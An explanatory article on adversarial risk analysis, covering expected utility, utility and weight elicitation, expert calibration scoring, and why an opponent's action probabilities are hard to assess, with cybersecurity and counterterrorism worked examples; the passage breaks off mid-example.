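# Assessing the Probabilities of an Opponent's Actions in Decision Analysis

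## What must be assessed before acting against an opponent?

Decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. An analyst identifies the available actions and their possible results, assesses how likely each result is and how much the decision-maker would like or dislike it, and then combines these assessments to compare the actions. Some of the uncertainty may come from weather or machinery, and some from an opponent, which is another party with its own aims, such as a burglar, a rival bidder or a hostile state.

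A company choosing its cybersecurity controls faces an opponent, a criminal who examines the controls it installs and then decides whether to attack. The company's loss depends on both choices and on luck, since an attack may fail. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues use this case in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling* to introduce the judgements the company needs. In examples like this, the decision-maker is the defender and the opponent is the attacker. The letter *d* stands for the defender's decision, *a* for the attacker's action and *s* for the outcome.

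### Outcomes, utilities and probabilities

The arithmetic is easier to see first in a decision without an opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker can take the umbrella or leave it, and will end up dry but encumbered, dry and free, or wet.

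A utility is a number that measures how strongly the decision-maker prefers an outcome. Suppose the walker gives 10 to being dry and free, 5 to being dry with an umbrella and 0 to being wet. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it gives 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it.

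Utilities have to capture the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking. If the three numbers were 8, 4 and 2, the walker would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would now score 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Utility is also not the same as money, and it need not be selfish, since a person can give a high utility to somebody else's safety.

The 0.6 is a subjective probability, meaning the walker's degree of belief that it will rain. Two people with different evidence can hold different subjective probabilities for the same event, but each person's probabilities must be consistent with the rules of probability. For example, they must add up to one over a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities. This interpretation suits events that have no long record of similar cases, which is usually true of a particular criminal's attack on a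 particular company.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. This rule describes how people should choose, but they often choose otherwise, which complicates using it to predict an opponent.

### The formula and its three inputs

The company has two layers of uncertainty where the walker had one. It does not know what the criminal will do, and even if it did, it would not know how the attack would end. Its expected utility for a decision *d* is therefore a double sum:

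$$EU(d) = \sum_{a} \left[ \sum_{s} u(d,s)\, p(s \mid d,a) \right] p(a \mid d)$$

The inner sum runs over the outcomes. It holds one attack fixed and averages the company's utilities over the ways in which that attack could end. The outer sum then averages those results over the attacks that the criminal might choose, with "no attack" as one of them. The company repeats the calculation for each set of controls and picks the highest total. It needs three inputs:

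- $u(d,s)$, its own utility for ending up with outcome *s* after decision *d*, including what the decision itself cost
- $p(s \mid d,a)$, its probability for outcome *s* if it decides *d* and the opponent does *a* (the bar means "given")
- $p(a \mid d)$, its probability that the opponent does *a* after seeing *d*, which is the action distribution

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, call the action distribution the hardest of the three to obtain in practice. The other two come from utility assessment and conventional risk analysis, which are both mature fields.

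A numerical example from Ríos Insua and colleagues shows how much a decision can depend on the probability of an attack. A computer user has to connect to a site by one of two routes. The safe route costs €150,000. The other is free but exposes the user to a criminal, who might destroy assets worth up to €200,000. For €50,000, the user can add a security key to the free route, which cuts the expected loss from an attack from 60% of those assets to 30%.

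| Decision | Utility if no attack | Utility if attacked | Probability of attack | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | −89.02 | no attack possible | 0 | −89.02 |
| Cheap route, no key | 0 | −162.32 | 0.66 | −107.13 |
| Cheap route with key | −3.48 | −111.50 | 0.23 | −28.32 |

The "if attacked" column is the inner sum, which averages over the possible sizes of the loss. An attack on the bare cheap route costs €120,000 on average, less than the price of the safe route, but has a far lower utility. The user is risk-averse, so the chance of losing nearly everything counts for more than its share of the average.

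With these numbers, the user should take the cheap route and buy the key. The safe route would be better only if the user put the probability of an attack above about 0.79 with the key and above about 0.55 without it. Someone with the same budget, tastes and view of what an attack would do could choose differently just because they had a different opinion of how likely the criminal was to attack.

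### The opponent's decision as an uncertain event

Analysts often draw such problems as influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision, a circle for an uncertain event and a hexagon for somebody's utility. An arrow into a circle or hexagon means that the earlier item influences the later one. An arrow into a square means that whoever makes that decision already knows the earlier item.

A diagram of the whole conflict between the company and the criminal has two squares, one for each party's decision. Arrows run from both squares to a single circle, which represents the outcome of the attack. Arrows then run from the circle to two hexagons, one for each party, because the two value the outcome differently. Another arrow runs from the company's square to the criminal's because the criminal sees the company's controls before acting.

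The company's own diagram is smaller. It omits the criminal's hexagon because the company is not trying to satisfy the criminal. The criminal's square becomes a circle because the attack, like the outcome that follows it, is an uncertain event to the company. The arrow from the company's decision to the attack remains, but it now means that the probability of each attack depends on the controls. The circle represents this probability, $p(a \mid d)$. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, make the same conversion for a government facing terrorists. The defender can then solve the problem with ordinary decision analysis.

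### Whether the opponent sees the decision

The company's problem is sequential because the opponent sees its decision before acting. The company therefore needs a separate probability distribution over the opponent's actions for each decision it is considering, so five possible packages of controls require five distributions. This lets the analysis account for deterrence. In the connection example, the key limits the damage from an attack and also lowers the probability of one from 0.66 to 0.23.

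The sequence of moves can be longer. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) includes a version in which the defender installs controls, the attacker observes them and attacks, and the defender then tries to recover. In the running example of *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), a convoy chooses its route through a city during an insurgency, and an opponent can reduce the rewards of its choices.

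In a simultaneous problem, the opponent has to act without seeing the decision *d*, even if the two sides act at different times. Two firms that seal their bids on different days face a simultaneous problem, because neither can react to the other's bid. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks treat sealed-bid auctions this way in *One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*. Because the opponent cannot respond to *d*, a single distribution $p(a)$ replaces $p(a \mid d)$ in the formula for every decision.

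Rios and Rios Insua give an example in which the US Department of Homeland Security decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists, who don't know its decision, decide whether to attempt a hijacking. If no hijacking succeeds, the department's utility is 100 without marshals and 80 with them, because marshals cost money. If one succeeds, its utility is 10 without marshals and 0 with them. The department believes that an attempt has a 0.1 probability of succeeding with marshals aboard and 0.8 without them, and that the probability of an attempt is 0.75.

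With marshals, the department's expected utility is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 80 = 72 if there is an attempt and 80 if there is none. Since the department puts the probability of an attempt at 0.75, its overall expected utility is 0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 80 = 74. Without marshals, the two figures are 28 and 100, and the overall expected utility is 46. The department should therefore use the marshals unless its probability of an attempt falls below about 0.31, the point at which the two options are equally good.

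A simultaneous problem requires fewer numbers, but they can be harder to assess. The terrorists will be guessing whether marshals are on board, so the department has to judge what they are likely to guess.

### Advising one party or all of them

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, analyzes the same conflicts from every party's side at once. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) explain that if all the players announced their equilibrium strategies at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider. A strategy may be a random mix of actions, as when an inspector audits at random.

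The marshals example illustrates this if we give the terrorists definite preferences, which Rios and Rios Insua leave uncertain. Suppose that a successful hijacking is worth 100 to them, a failed one 0 and staying at home 20, and that they share the department's estimates of success. Then no pair of fixed choices passes the announcement test. If the department uses marshals, an attempt is worth only 10 to the terrorists, so they stay at home. But then the department would rather save the cost of the marshals. An attempt is worth 80 without marshals, so the terrorists try, and the department would rather use marshals again.

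In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize. The department uses marshals with probability 6/7, and the terrorists make an attempt with probability 5/16, or about 0.31. Each side is then indifferent between its two options, so neither can gain by changing. The 0.31 equals the department's break-even point because the terrorists' mix must leave the department indifferent. The equilibrium probability of an attack therefore depends on the department's utilities, not the terrorists' own. It is also far below the 0.75 that the department reached by judging what these particular terrorists were likely to do.

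Working out the equilibrium required both sides' utilities and probabilities. Game theorists usually assume that these are common knowledge, meaning that all the parties know them, know that the others know them, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains the idea with the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Every student may know this while believing that nobody else does. Once one of them says it aloud to the class, everybody knows that everybody knows, and the fact becomes common knowledge.

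Rios and Rios Insua find it unrealistic to assume that opponents know each other's preferences and beliefs in counterterrorism, where each side tries to conceal them. Sequential problems require somewhat less of this knowledge. Banks and colleagues point out that an attacker who can see the defence does not need to know the defender's judgements, though the defender must still know the attacker's. In John Harsanyi's 1967 theory of games with incomplete information, each party can keep private information about itself, but the probabilities that the parties assign to one another's private information are still common knowledge.

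The case for equilibrium is strongest when one adviser counsels every player. Holt and Roth observe that if such advice were not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by ignoring it while the others followed theirs. In decision analysis the adviser has only one client, so the company's consultant has no reason to recommend a defence that is best only against a criminal who plays an equilibrium strategy. If the evidence suggests that the criminal is careless or badly informed, the company should use that evidence. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, a talk with the same title as the later article, Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009) objected that equilibria give no partisan advice. Critics of the one-sided approach dispute whether a reasoning opponent's choice can properly have a probability.

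Adversarial risk analysis advises one party by modelling the opponent's decision problem and converting uncertainty about that problem into probabilities for the opponent's actions. Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) introduced the general framework in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, using a name already in occasional use. The framework builds on Bayesian work on games from 1982 by Kadane and Larkey and by Raiffa, who treated the opponent's choice as one more uncertain event but left open how to find its probabilities.

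## How are the ordinary inputs obtained?

The company in the opening example can work out its utilities and its outcome probabilities without predicting what the criminal will do. An analyst can ask the company's managers what they want and go back to them when their answers conflict. A fire or a disk failure does not react to the analysis, so past cases are a guide to future ones. The work still needs care because people answer questions about their own preferences inconsistently and tend to be too sure of what they know.

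### From objectives to a utility function

Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes one elicitation from start to finish. The client was Woodward-Clyde Consultants, a group of engineering consultancies, and Keeney reports the preferences of Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of its firms.

The work starts with a list of objectives, the things the decision-maker wants to achieve. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, give the example of a summer vacation, whose objectives might be to see a new part of the country, spend time outdoors and keep costs under control. People often leave objectives out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tried several remedies. People listed more objectives, of the same quality, if they saw the names of categories or if somebody challenged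 them directly with a warning.

Woodward-Clyde divided its overall aim into financial growth and growth in professional capabilities, and then into twelve narrower objectives. Nair and Keeney cut these to ten. They dropped the ability to attract investment from shareholders, for example, because retained earnings and pay already covered it.

Each objective needs a scale, which decision analysts call an attribute. The obvious attribute for retained earnings is the percentage of fees that the firm keeps. Staff training has no obvious attribute, so the firm scored a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3, and averaged the scores over the professional staff. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) recommends that attributes be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The training scale was hard to understand at first.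 The firm had set 2.25 as its ideal, but if a quarter of the staff had only bachelor's degrees, at least half would have needed doctorates to reach that average. Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1.

The analyst then finds a utility curve for each attribute by asking about gambles. A certainty equivalent is the sure result that a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble. Retained earnings could range from 0% to 8% of fees, so Keeney gave 0% a utility of 0 and 8% a utility of 1. Nair thought that a sure 2% was as good as an even chance of 0% or 8%, so 2% has a utility of 0.5. The average of that gamble is 4%, which makes Nair risk-averse. Further questions filled in the curve:

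| Gamble with equal chances | Certainty equivalent | Utility of the certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 8% | 2% | 0.5 |
| 0% or 2% | 0.75% | 0.25 |
| 2% or 8% | 4% | 0.75 |
| 4% or 8% | 5.5% | 0.875 |

As a check, Nair compared a sure 4% with a gamble that gave 8% with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. He was indifferent, which agrees with the 0.75 in the table.

This check uses an indifference probability. The analyst fixes the sure result and varies the chance of winning the gamble, rather than fixing the gamble and looking for a sure result that matches it. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, shows why this probability can serve as the utility. Someone who is indifferent between an outcome and a gamble on the best and worst outcomes can replace the outcome with the gamble. Doing this for every outcome of an action leaves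 a single gamble between the best and the worst. Its probability of the best outcome equals the action's expected utility, so the action with the highest expected utility offers the highest chance of the best outcome.

### Setting the weights

Analysts use trade-off questions to find how much each attribute matters. Keeney asked Nair what level of retained earnings, combined with the worst level of the retirement plan, would be as good as the best level of the retirement plan with no retained earnings. Nair said 3%. On his curve, 3% has a utility of 0.66, so the retirement plan's weight is 0.66 times the weight of retained earnings. Nine such questions fixed the ratios between all ten weights.

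One more question set the size of the weights. Nair compared a sure outcome, with retained earnings at their best and everything else at its worst, to a gamble that would put everything at its best or everything at its worst. He was indifferent when the chance of the best result was 0.67. Retained earnings therefore have a weight of 0.67, and the retirement plan has a weight of 0.66 × 0.67, or about 0.44.

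These weights apply only to the ranges in the questions. Retained earnings would deserve a much smaller weight if they could vary only between 0% and 1%. Keeney faults an earlier planning committee at the firm for choosing weights without considering the ranges.

Nair's ten weights add up to 4.505, so simply adding the weighted utilities would give the best possible result a score of 4.505 instead of 1. Keeney used a multiplicative formula instead:

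$$1 + k\,u = \prod_{i=1}^{10} \left(1 + k\,k_i\,u_i\right)$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility on attribute *i*, $k_i$ is its weight, and *k* is a constant that makes the best result score 1. For Nair, *k* was close to −1, so a very good result on one attribute could largely make up for poor results on others. The planning committee believed that high retained earnings would let the firm repair most other problems, but that this was less true over longer periods. Nair's indifference probability was 0.75 for a question about a single year and 0.67 for one about a three-year average.

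The formula also requires the trade-off between any two attributes to stay the same whatever the levels of the others. This condition failed when Nair and Keeney tried to split pay into separate attributes for senior, middle and junior staff. The earnings they would give up for a junior pay rise depended on how much the senior staff were getting. So they went back to a single attribute for pay.

People do not always treat probabilities at face value, which can distort their answers to questions about gambles. Someone who reacts to an even chance of winning as if it were a 40% chance will give a low certainty equivalent and look more risk-averse than they are. Wakker and Deneffe (1996) proposed a method that avoids this problem by comparing gambles with one another. Suppose that raising a prize from €100 to €150 exactly compensates a person for a cut in what they would get if they lost, and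 that raising it from €150 to €220 compensates them for the same cut. The two increases must then add the same utility for that person, whatever they think the chance of winning is. The method needs a few more questions than the usual methods, and its gambles are more complicated.

### Fitting a risk-aversion coefficient

An analyst can avoid most of these questions by assuming a shape for the utility curve and fitting it to one answer. Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues use a common choice, the exponential curve, for the computer user who must choose between two routes to a site. They write the utility of a cost of *x* euros as $1 - e^{\lambda x}$, where the risk-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ is larger for more risk-averse people.

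To find it, the analyst could ask the user to compare a certain loss of €100,000 with a gamble that loses €200,000 with probability *q* and otherwise nothing. The analyst varies *q* until the user is indifferent, and then sets the two expected utilities equal:

$$1 - e^{100{,}000\lambda} = q\left(1 - e^{200{,}000\lambda}\right) \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{1}{100{,}000}\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

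Someone who cares only about the average loss will answer 0.5, which gives a coefficient of zero. An answer of 0.4 gives about 0.000004. The routing example uses 0.00003, which corresponds to an answer of about 0.047. A user who gives that answer would rather lose €100,000 for certain than take a one-in-twenty chance of losing €200,000. That might be reasonable if the larger loss would ruin them, but an analyst should describe this choice to the user before relying on the coefficient. A second question with different amounts would test whether the exponential shape fits.

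### Probabilities from records and event trees

The case study in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* concerns a Spanish document-management company with 60 people and 90 computers. The company faces fires and computer viruses as well as a hostile competitor. The analysts treat viruses as accidents because most spread so widely that an infection is effectively random from the company's point of view. They use data for some uncertainties and expert judgement where they have no data.

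An event tree breaks an accident into steps and gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a fire starts in a given year with probability 0.02, the sprinklers then fail with probability 0.06, and the fire brigade then arrives too late with probability 0.25. The probability of losing the building is 0.02 × 0.06 × 0.25 = 0.0003. The tree also shows which steps a control affects. A fire detector, for example, makes a fire less harmful but no less likely to start.

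Some of these numbers come from failure records. Analysts often describe their uncertainty about a proportion with a beta distribution, written Be(α, β), which has a mean of α/(α + β). For the sprinklers' failure rate, an analyst might start with Be(1, 9), which has a mean of 0.1, and then learn that the sprinklers failed in 2 tests out of 40. The analyst adds the 2 failures to the first number and the 38 successes to the second, which gives Be(3, 47), with a mean of 0.06.

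Rare or new events leave few records, so analysts ask experts for probabilities, which have well-known faults. Booker discusses these faults in *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, which concerns the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail. When experts give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range can be two or three times too narrow. They hold on to first impressions and overestimate the frequency of events that come easily to mind. They can contradict themselves, such as by giving an event a probability of 0.05 and later giving 0.90 to its not happening. Booker recommends interviewing experts in person and probing their reasoning, and suggests asking for odds or rankings if they are not used to thinking in probabilities.

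### Testing and combining experts

Structured expert judgement is a set of formal procedures for getting probabilities from experts, checking them and combining them. Roger Cooke's version, the classical model, tests the experts on questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain how it works.

An expert states three quantiles for each unknown quantity. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The analyst needs answers to some of the questions. The others are calibration questions from the same field, such as questions about figures that an agency is about to publish.

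The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst measures how far an expert's results depart from these shares with the statistic

$$2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where *N* is the number of calibration questions, $s_k$ is the share of true answers that fell in bin *k* and $p_k$ is the share that should have. The expert's accuracy score is the approximate probability that an expert with perfectly accurate quantiles would do at least this badly by chance. Colson and Cooke illustrate the idea with a simpler test on ten questions, where one answer should fall outside the expert's 90% ranges. A perfectly accurate expert would have three or more outside with probability 0.07, and five or more with probability only 0.002.

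Experts could do well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also scores how narrow their ranges are. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff. Accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands or more, while narrowness scores differ by a factor of about three, so an inaccurate expert gains little by giving narrow ranges. The final distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

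Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage that ship-borne invasive species have done in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered thirteen calibration questions. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to less than one in a hundred million, and only two received any weight. The weighted combination scored 0.93 for accuracy, compared with 0.04 for a combination that weighted all nine equally. The equally weighted combination gave similar central estimates, but its 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

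The spread of scores in that panel was not unusual. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, only 87 of about 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. Researchers used some of the calibration questions in each study to weight the experts by performance, then tested the weights on the rest. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. A test on the questions the studies set out to answer would be stronger evidence, but the true values for those questions seldom become available.

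The scoring also assumes that the calibration questions are independent, which they may not be. In one panel, eight questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, so a worldwide surge could have made a good expert wrong on all of them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found in simulations that such dependence could lead the usual test to reject up to 68% of accurate experts instead of the intended 5%. In three real panels, 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Correcting for this changed some experts' weights but not the overall verdict on any panel. Researchers still disagree about whether performance weights beat equal weights on new questions.

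### Why honest probabilities score best

Experts who know they will be scored might shade their answers to get a better score. A strictly proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because experts get their best expected score only by stating what they believe.

The Brier score is a strictly proper rule for events that either happen or do not. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If an expert believes that an event has probability *b* but reports *r*, the expected score is

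$$b(1-r)^2 + (1-b)r^2 = (r-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

The expert controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when *r* equals *b*. An expert whose belief is 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 if they report it honestly and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 0.9.

Using the plain difference instead of its square would reward exaggeration. The same expert would then expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but 0.30 for reporting 1, and so would do better by claiming to be certain.

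According to Colson and Cooke, honesty is the best policy under the classical model's score only asymptotically, that is, over a large set of questions. With the ten or so calibration questions of a typical study, the guarantee is therefore only approximate. Calleo reports that critics object to the score because it is not a proper scoring rule.

### The user's side of the routing example

The computer user from the previous section can now fill in every input except the criminal's behaviour. The utility curve is exponential, with a coefficient of 0.00003.

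Three of the results follow directly from the utility function. The safe route costs €150,000, so its utility is $1 - e^{4.5} = -89.02$. The cheap route costs nothing if there is no attack, so its utility is 0. Adding the €50,000 key lowers that to $1 - e^{1.5} = -3.48$.

An attack has an uncertain cost, so the user needs distributions for the fraction lost. Ríos Insua and colleagues use Be(0.36, 0.24) without the key and Be(0.6, 1.4) with it, which give the average losses of 60% and 30% mentioned earlier. Writing these fractions as $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the expected utilities after an attack are

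$$1 - E\left[e^{6\theta_1}\right] = 1 - 163.32 = -162.32$$

$$1 - e^{1.5}\,E\left[e^{6\theta_2}\right] = 1 - 4.482 \times 25.10 = -111.50$$

where *E* means the average over the distribution and the 6 is 0.00003 times the €200,000 of assets at risk. The averaging has to come after the exponential. Putting the mean loss of 60% straight into the utility formula would give only −35.6, because it would ignore the chance of losing nearly everything, which has a utility of about −400.

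Converting each expected utility back into a certain loss makes the numbers easier to judge:

| Situation | Average cost | Expected utility | Equally bad certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | €150,000 | −89.02 | €150,000 |
| Cheap route, no key, no attack | €0 | 0 | €0 |
| Cheap route, no key, attack | €120,000 | −162.32 | about €170,000 |
| Cheap route with key, no attack | €50,000 | −3.48 | €50,000 |
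| Cheap route with key, attack | €110,000 | −111.50 | about €157,000 |

The two loss distributions have variances of 0.15 and 0.07, which Ríos Insua and colleagues describe as standard deviations. The actual standard deviations are about 0.39 and 0.26, so the losses are much more uncertain than the description suggests. Without the key, an attack is likely to destroy either very little or almost everything. Beta distributions with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.07 would give expected utilities of about −52 and −29 after an attack. The safe route, at −89, would then be the worst choice even if an attack were certain.

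The risk-aversion coefficient matters as much. For a user who answered 0.4 instead of 0.047 to the gamble question, an attack on the unprotected route would be as bad as a certain loss of about €132,000, and the safe route would again be the worst choice whatever the criminal did.

Besides the published inputs, the user needs the probability of an attack, which is $p_1$ without the key and $p_2$ with it. The expected utility of the cheap route is then $-162.32\,p_1$ without the key and $-3.48 - 108.02\,p_2$ with it.

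## Why is the opponent's action distribution the hardest input?

In the routing example, the computer user's own preferences and ordinary risk analysis do little to help estimate the probability that the criminal will attack. There are few relevant cases to count, and the criminal will not answer questions honestly. The chance of an attack depends on which route the user picks, what the criminal can find out, how the criminal reasons and what the criminal expects the user to do.

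### Past cases are scarce and can mislead

An analyst can estimate how often sprinklers fail from 40 tests because the next test will be much like the others. But a particular group may have attempted a particular kind of attack only twice, or never, so the analyst has little or no data. *Adversarial classification* (2018) describes a similar problem for a program that sorts data into classes while somebody alters the data to fool it. The designer can learn from clean data how the classes normally look, but those data contain no attacks, so the designer has to think strategically to assess the probability of each alteration.

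Even a long record can point the wrong way. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, invent a history of 2,111 attacks of two types, by two kinds of team:

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite teams | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary teams | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
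| All teams | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender knows only the bottom row. Type A attacks seem about four times as likely to succeed, so the defender strengthens defences against them. But both kinds of team do better with type B. Type A has the higher overall rate only because elite teams made most of those attacks, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. If the new defences lead every team to use type B, and each kind of team succeeds with it as often as before, the share of attacks that succeed will rise from 29% to about 49%.

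The example shows that success rates from past attacks partly reflect which teams chose which attack, and those choices can change. However, it depends on only eleven type B attacks by elite teams, and it does not explain why elite teams so rarely chose their better option.

### The opponent hides its aims

Keeney was able to interview Keshavan Nair, but an opponent will not agree to an interview. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) repeat a point from Keeney's later work that adversaries would have to reveal their beliefs and preferences for us to know them precisely, which they are unlikely to do in fields like security, where people conceal information.

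The analyst can try to infer the opponent's aims from its behaviour, but the opponent may shape that behaviour to mislead the analyst. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) raises this problem for cyber threats, where an attacker who anticipates how an analyst will explain its visible behaviour can change it accordingly. For example, a competitor stealing one company's documents might make the theft look like a common virus, so that the company records an accident and learns nothing about its opponent.

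### The probabilities change with the decision

William Landes found in a 1978 study that far fewer hijackings took place in the three years after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. *Testing a rational choice model* also found that new attempts became less likely after metal detectors and police at checkpoints made arrest more certain.

Some terrorists seem to have switched to other kinds of attack. Using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, Enders and Sandler (1993) found that the detectors reduced hijackings and diplomatic incidents but increased assassinations, kidnappings and other hostage-taking. According to University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders found a one-for-one shift from hijackings to other complex operations, which left the total number of incidents unchanged. These findings rest on the timing of the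 changes, not on experiments. If they are right, a government that counted only the drop in hijackings would have greatly overestimated how much its detectors reduced terrorism.

This dependence on the defence also makes action distributions hard to check. The defender sees the opponent's response only to the option chosen, so the probabilities for the rejected options are never tested.

### Rankings that defeat or fulfil themselves

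An attacker may react to the defender's analysis as well as to its defences. Brown and Cox imagine that the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and that the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail, so it carries out the third. The two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. Reordering the list would not help, because the attacker would again choose whatever came third.

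The second attacker in Brown and Cox's article has little idea which attacks would work, so it attempts whichever one the defender's experts rank as most likely to succeed. Brown and Cox point out that a random number generator would do as well as the experts, because any attack ranked first becomes the one that happens.

A ranking of natural hazards cannot defeat or fulfil itself in this way, because the chance of an earthquake does not depend on what anybody believes. If a government ranks earthquakes above floods, people may strengthen their buildings and so reduce the damage from an earthquake, but an earthquake remains just as likely.

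Both examples depend on the attacker knowing the ranking. A defender who understood the first attacker's rule could privately predict the third attack correctly. So the examples show that publishing some forecasts makes them wrong, which is a narrower problem than being unable to forecast at all. Keeping the forecast secret would solve this problem only for a defender who also knew how the attacker chose.

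### How the opponent reasons

Banks and colleagues call this doubt about the opponent's method concept uncertainty. They illustrate it with Daphne and Apollo, who are submitting sealed bids for a rare book. If Daphne has not examined the book, she is uncertain about its condition. She is also uncertain what the book is worth to Apollo, how much money he has and what he thinks his chances are. Even if she knew all this, she might not know whether Apollo will calculate an equilibrium bid or simply offer some fraction of what the book is worth to him.

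An opponent's method of choosing can matter as much as its aims. Suppose an attacker assigns a utility of 1 to success, 0 to failure and 0.4 to not attacking, and believes that an attack has a 0.6 chance of succeeding. If it maximizes expected utility, it will certainly attack. Gomez and colleagues also consider a rule in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to its utility, and under that rule the same attacker attacks with probability 0.6. Rios and Rios Insua object to an earlier use of proportional probabilities for terrorists because somebody who maximizes expected utility would always take the best option. That is true, but the defender may not know whether the attacker maximizes expected utility.

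An attacker might not have definite probabilities. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) argues that someone exploring an unfamiliar network usually cannot estimate the chance that an exploit will work or that an administrator will notice. A model that starts from the attacker's probabilities would then include beliefs that the attacker does not hold.

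The opponent's reasoning can also affect the outcome probabilities, which the previous section treated as ordinary risk analysis. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some threshold. Suppose this chance changes daily and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits two days and has a success rate of 0.75, while one with a threshold of 0.9 waits ten days and has a success rate of 0.95. An engineer who tested the same defences on random days would measure an average success rate of 0.5.

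### When each side predicts the other

In the marshals example, the department has to judge how likely the terrorists think it is that marshals are aboard. The terrorists' estimate depends on what they think the department expects them to do, and this reasoning about each other's expectations has no natural end.

Rios and Rios Insua model as many of these layers as the defender has information about. For the last layer, they use a distribution that expresses little or no information, then check whether the recommended decision is sensitive to that distribution. If the decision is sensitive, the defender needs more intelligence. Level-k reasoning is another way to limit the number of layers.

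The regress can return even when the opponent sees the decision, because the decision may reveal a secret. In another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, a defender has secretly divided its resources equally between two sites. It can move some of them, and the attacker will see the move but not the original division. The chance that an attack fails equals the share of resources at the attacked site. The defender suspects that the attacker overestimates the protection at Site 1.

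The defender's best decision is to move 15% of the resources from Site 1 to Site 2, leaving 35% at Site 1 and 65% at Site 2. The defender then gives an attack on Site 2 a probability of 0.94, so the overall chance that the attack fails is 0.94 × 0.65 + 0.06 × 0.35 = 0.63, compared with 0.50 without the move. Moving much more would lead the attacker to realize that Site 1 had become the weaker target. To arrive at 0.94, the defender has to judge what the attacker believes about the original division and how the attacker will interpret the move. This also requires judging how the attacker thinks the defender expects the attacker to respond.

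### What the attacker can find out

Brown and Cox isolate the effect of information in an example where the defender knows the attacker's aim and method. The attacker can carry out only one of two plans, A or B. Both sides initially believe that A has a 0.3 chance of succeeding and B a 0.6 chance. The attacker cares only about success and always chooses the plan with the better chance.

A successful attack kills 1 million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. These measures do not affect an attack's chance of success, so they do not affect the attacker's choice.

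If the attacker can learn nothing more, it will choose B. Protecting B alone saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the defender should protect B.

Now suppose that the attacker can first find out whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it learns that B will succeed, and it goes ahead. With probability 0.4 it learns that B will fail and tries A instead, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Protecting B alone still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defence now saves

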